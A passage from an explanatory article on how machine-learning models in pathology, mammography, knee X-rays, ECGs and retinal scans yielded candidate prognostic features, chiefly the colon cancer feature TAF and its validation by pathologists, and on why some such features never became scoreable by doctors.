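Five people then judged whether each of 200 patches contained TAF. Two pathologists agreed with the software 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and three non-pathologists agreed with it between 90.0% and 95.5% of the time. People could evidently learn the pattern from examples. But recognizing it in a patch is easier than judging a whole tumor, and the test didn't show whether human scores predict survival.

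### Pathologists score the feature themselves

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches and practiced on local cases. They then examined all of each patient's tumor slides under a microscope, without knowing the patient's outcome. They scored TAF as absent, present in one place, in several places or widespread.

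The pathologists initially agreed on 72% of patients when using all four categories. They agreed on 90% when judging only whether TAF was widespread, which gave a κ of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite κ values of 0.23 to 0.28 for judging whether a tumor has invaded small vessels, which is an established warning sign. The comparison somewhat favors TAF because the two pathologists worked at the same hospital and had practiced together.

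After resolving their disagreements, they compared the scores with survival. The table shows hazard ratios relative to patients without TAF, adjusted for cancer stage, with 95% confidence intervals.

| TAF | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
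| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Widespread TAF still predicted both outcomes after the team also adjusted for age, sex, tumor grade and several other factors, although the result for cancer deaths was barely significant (p = 0.047). Only 36 patients were recorded as having died of the cancer, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

L'Imperio and colleagues say the association depends on the quantity of TAF, but the table seems to show a threshold instead, with no sign of extra risk until TAF is widespread. Their main planned analysis used a lower threshold, counting TAF as "present" if it appeared in several places or was widespread. By that definition, TAF predicted death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.55) but not death from the cancer (1.86, confidence interval 0.95 to 3.62).

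In *Learning from deep learning* (2023), Google Research says that, as far as it knows, this work is the first to show that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The claim is reasonable, since TAF met all four conditions in patients from another country. But that test involved one hospital and two readers, and Google helped design the study and analyze the results.

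### A similar feature found without a network

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described nearly the same pattern from their own experience at the microscope. They call it SARIFA, short for "Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area". A tumor is positive if at least one tumor gland, or a group of at least five tumor cells, touches fat cells at the tumor's advancing edge, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between. TAF only requires tumor cells to be close to fat, with no set distance.

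In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), researchers who had worked on TAF or SARIFA compared the two features. Of 175 published patches with TAF, 67% also met the definition of SARIFA, while none of 125 patches without TAF did. Of 138 tumors without SARIFA, 45 had TAF, but survival was not significantly worse for patients with those 45 tumors than for the others. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact between tumor and fat is what matters.

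This result comes closest to a failed replication of TAF, but it is weak evidence against TAF. The groups were small, and the team had only one slide for most patients and recorded only whether TAF was present. In Monza, TAF predicted survival only when it was widespread, so counting any amount of TAF as present could have hidden the effect.

SARIFA itself has more support. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined results from eight groups of patients. After adjustment for other risk factors, patients with the feature had a higher rate of death from the cancer (hazard ratio 1.77, confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01) and from any cause (1.53, 1.39 to 1.68). Agreement in scoring the feature (κ) ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 across studies. However, every study used existing records, and some of the researchers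 who conducted the review had helped develop the feature. There were also too few studies to check whether disappointing results had gone unpublished.

*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used machine learning to find signs that colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. One of its features showed a related pattern, mainly fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumor cells. The similarity is encouraging, but the study's slides came from Stanford and the same Austrian archive, and only 11 of the 35 example patches that Reitsam's team examined met the definition of SARIFA.

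SARIFA's history also shows how the colon cancer signal was hidden. Pathologists could always see tumor cells and fat on a slide, but they had overlooked that finding them together is linked to survival.

### Mammograms, knees and ECGs

Researchers have explained part of Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years, but they don't yet have a feature that doctors can score. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis*, Mirai analyzes the four X-ray images from a routine screening, and its developers trained it on 210,819 screening exams from a Boston hospital. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better* describes Mirai as largely a black box whose good performance nobody has clearly explained.

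Donnelly and colleagues (2024) replaced much of Mirai with a measure of the difference between the two breasts. This is a sensible measure because a woman's breasts share the same age, genes and hormones, so a difference between them is less likely than their overall appearance to reflect those factors. But a small existing tumor could cause the difference, in which case the model would be detecting cancer early rather than finding a sign of future risk. For the difference to pass the scoring test, radiologists would need a written rule for which differences count, and their own scores would have to predict cancer.

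A feature derived from Mirai would also need to be checked in several countries. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a C-index of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, but *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports only 0.63 in Mexican women. In the Mexican study, the C-index was 0.63 on one make of machine and 0.55 on another, although the confidence intervals overlapped widely. If the equipment affects Mirai's score, it may also affect a feature derived from Mirai.

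Researchers can use a model to predict pain from knee X-rays, but they have not identified a feature behind the predictions that radiologists could add to a report. Pierson and colleagues (2021) found that a model accounted for more of patients' pain than the standard severity grade did, which suggests that the grade misses something related to pain. They did not identify what it was.

Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues have worked on ECG signs of sudden cardiac death. An ECG sign should be easier to define than a texture in an X-ray, because doctors can measure the height and width of a wave, and methods like FactorECG can redraw a trace to show what changes. Confirming that the sign predicts sudden death is harder, because such deaths are rare and researchers would need ECGs from a very large number of new patients.

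### Retinal markers found without labels

Networks can also produce candidate features without being trained to predict any outcome. In *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning*, researchers trained an autoencoder to compress 54,900 OCT scans from 1,094 patients in a trial for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The network encoded each vertical column of a scan as 20 numbers, and the team mapped each number across the retina to see what it represented.

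Some of the 20 features matched signs that doctors already use. One was strongly correlated with retinal thickness (0.73) and closely followed pockets of fluid. Retina specialists could not match another feature, a4, to any known marker. It showed the pattern of large vessels in the choroid, with gaps in the center in patients who saw poorly, and its correlation with sharpness of vision was 0.30.

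The a4 feature was also weaker in eyes with more known signs of disease. Fluid or abnormal tissue can block light on its way to the choroid, so the gaps might be shadows of damage that doctors already measure. Researchers could test this by comparing eyes with the same amount of fluid and abnormal tissue. They would also need a definition that readers can apply to an ordinary scan rather than to the network's map.

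The abstract makes the learned features look better than the full results do. It reports that they explained 46% of the variation in vision, compared with 29% for conventional markers, but those figures are for vision in dim light, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). For ordinary sharpness of vision, the shares were 29% and 20% (p = 0.04), and the learned features explained 21% in 100 patients from outside the trial. These results come from a second set of 20 numbers that summarize the whole scan and can't be mapped to any location, so they provide little evidence about a4.

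Another approach, anomaly detection, trains a model on normal scans and flags whatever looks different. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach mostly finds established signs with sharp edges and strong contrast, such as fluid, and has trouble with subtle ones. This seriously limits its use for discovering hidden signals, because doctors have probably noticed the conspicuous signs already. The review mentions two candidates that did not match known markers, a4 and a category from a 2019 study, but it mentions no test in which doctors scored either one.

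### Why the colon cancer feature succeeded

TAF fits in a patch about half a millimeter wide, so a person can see all of it at once. The survival network averaged information from separate patches, so it was more likely to rely on local patterns than on the layout of a whole slide. By contrast, the signal for self-reported race appears in nearly every part of a chest X-ray, and the number of vessel branches in a retina is hard to judge without counting.

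Pathologists also had words already for everything in the TAF patches, so they only had to notice a combination of familiar things. Someone describing a4 has to explain why a familiar layer looks different.

Survival was easier to test because hospitals keep old tumor slides and records of deaths, so L'Imperio and colleagues could use years of patient follow-up without waiting for new results. Pathologists also have a reason to learn the feature, since a better prediction of survival could affect treatment. But an important outcome isn't enough to produce a named feature. Pain matters to patients too, and the knee model didn't produce one.

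With only one clear success, it is impossible to tell which of these advantages was essential. Applying the same patch-sorting method to knee X-rays or mammograms would help show whether the success came from the method or from colon tissue being easier to describe.
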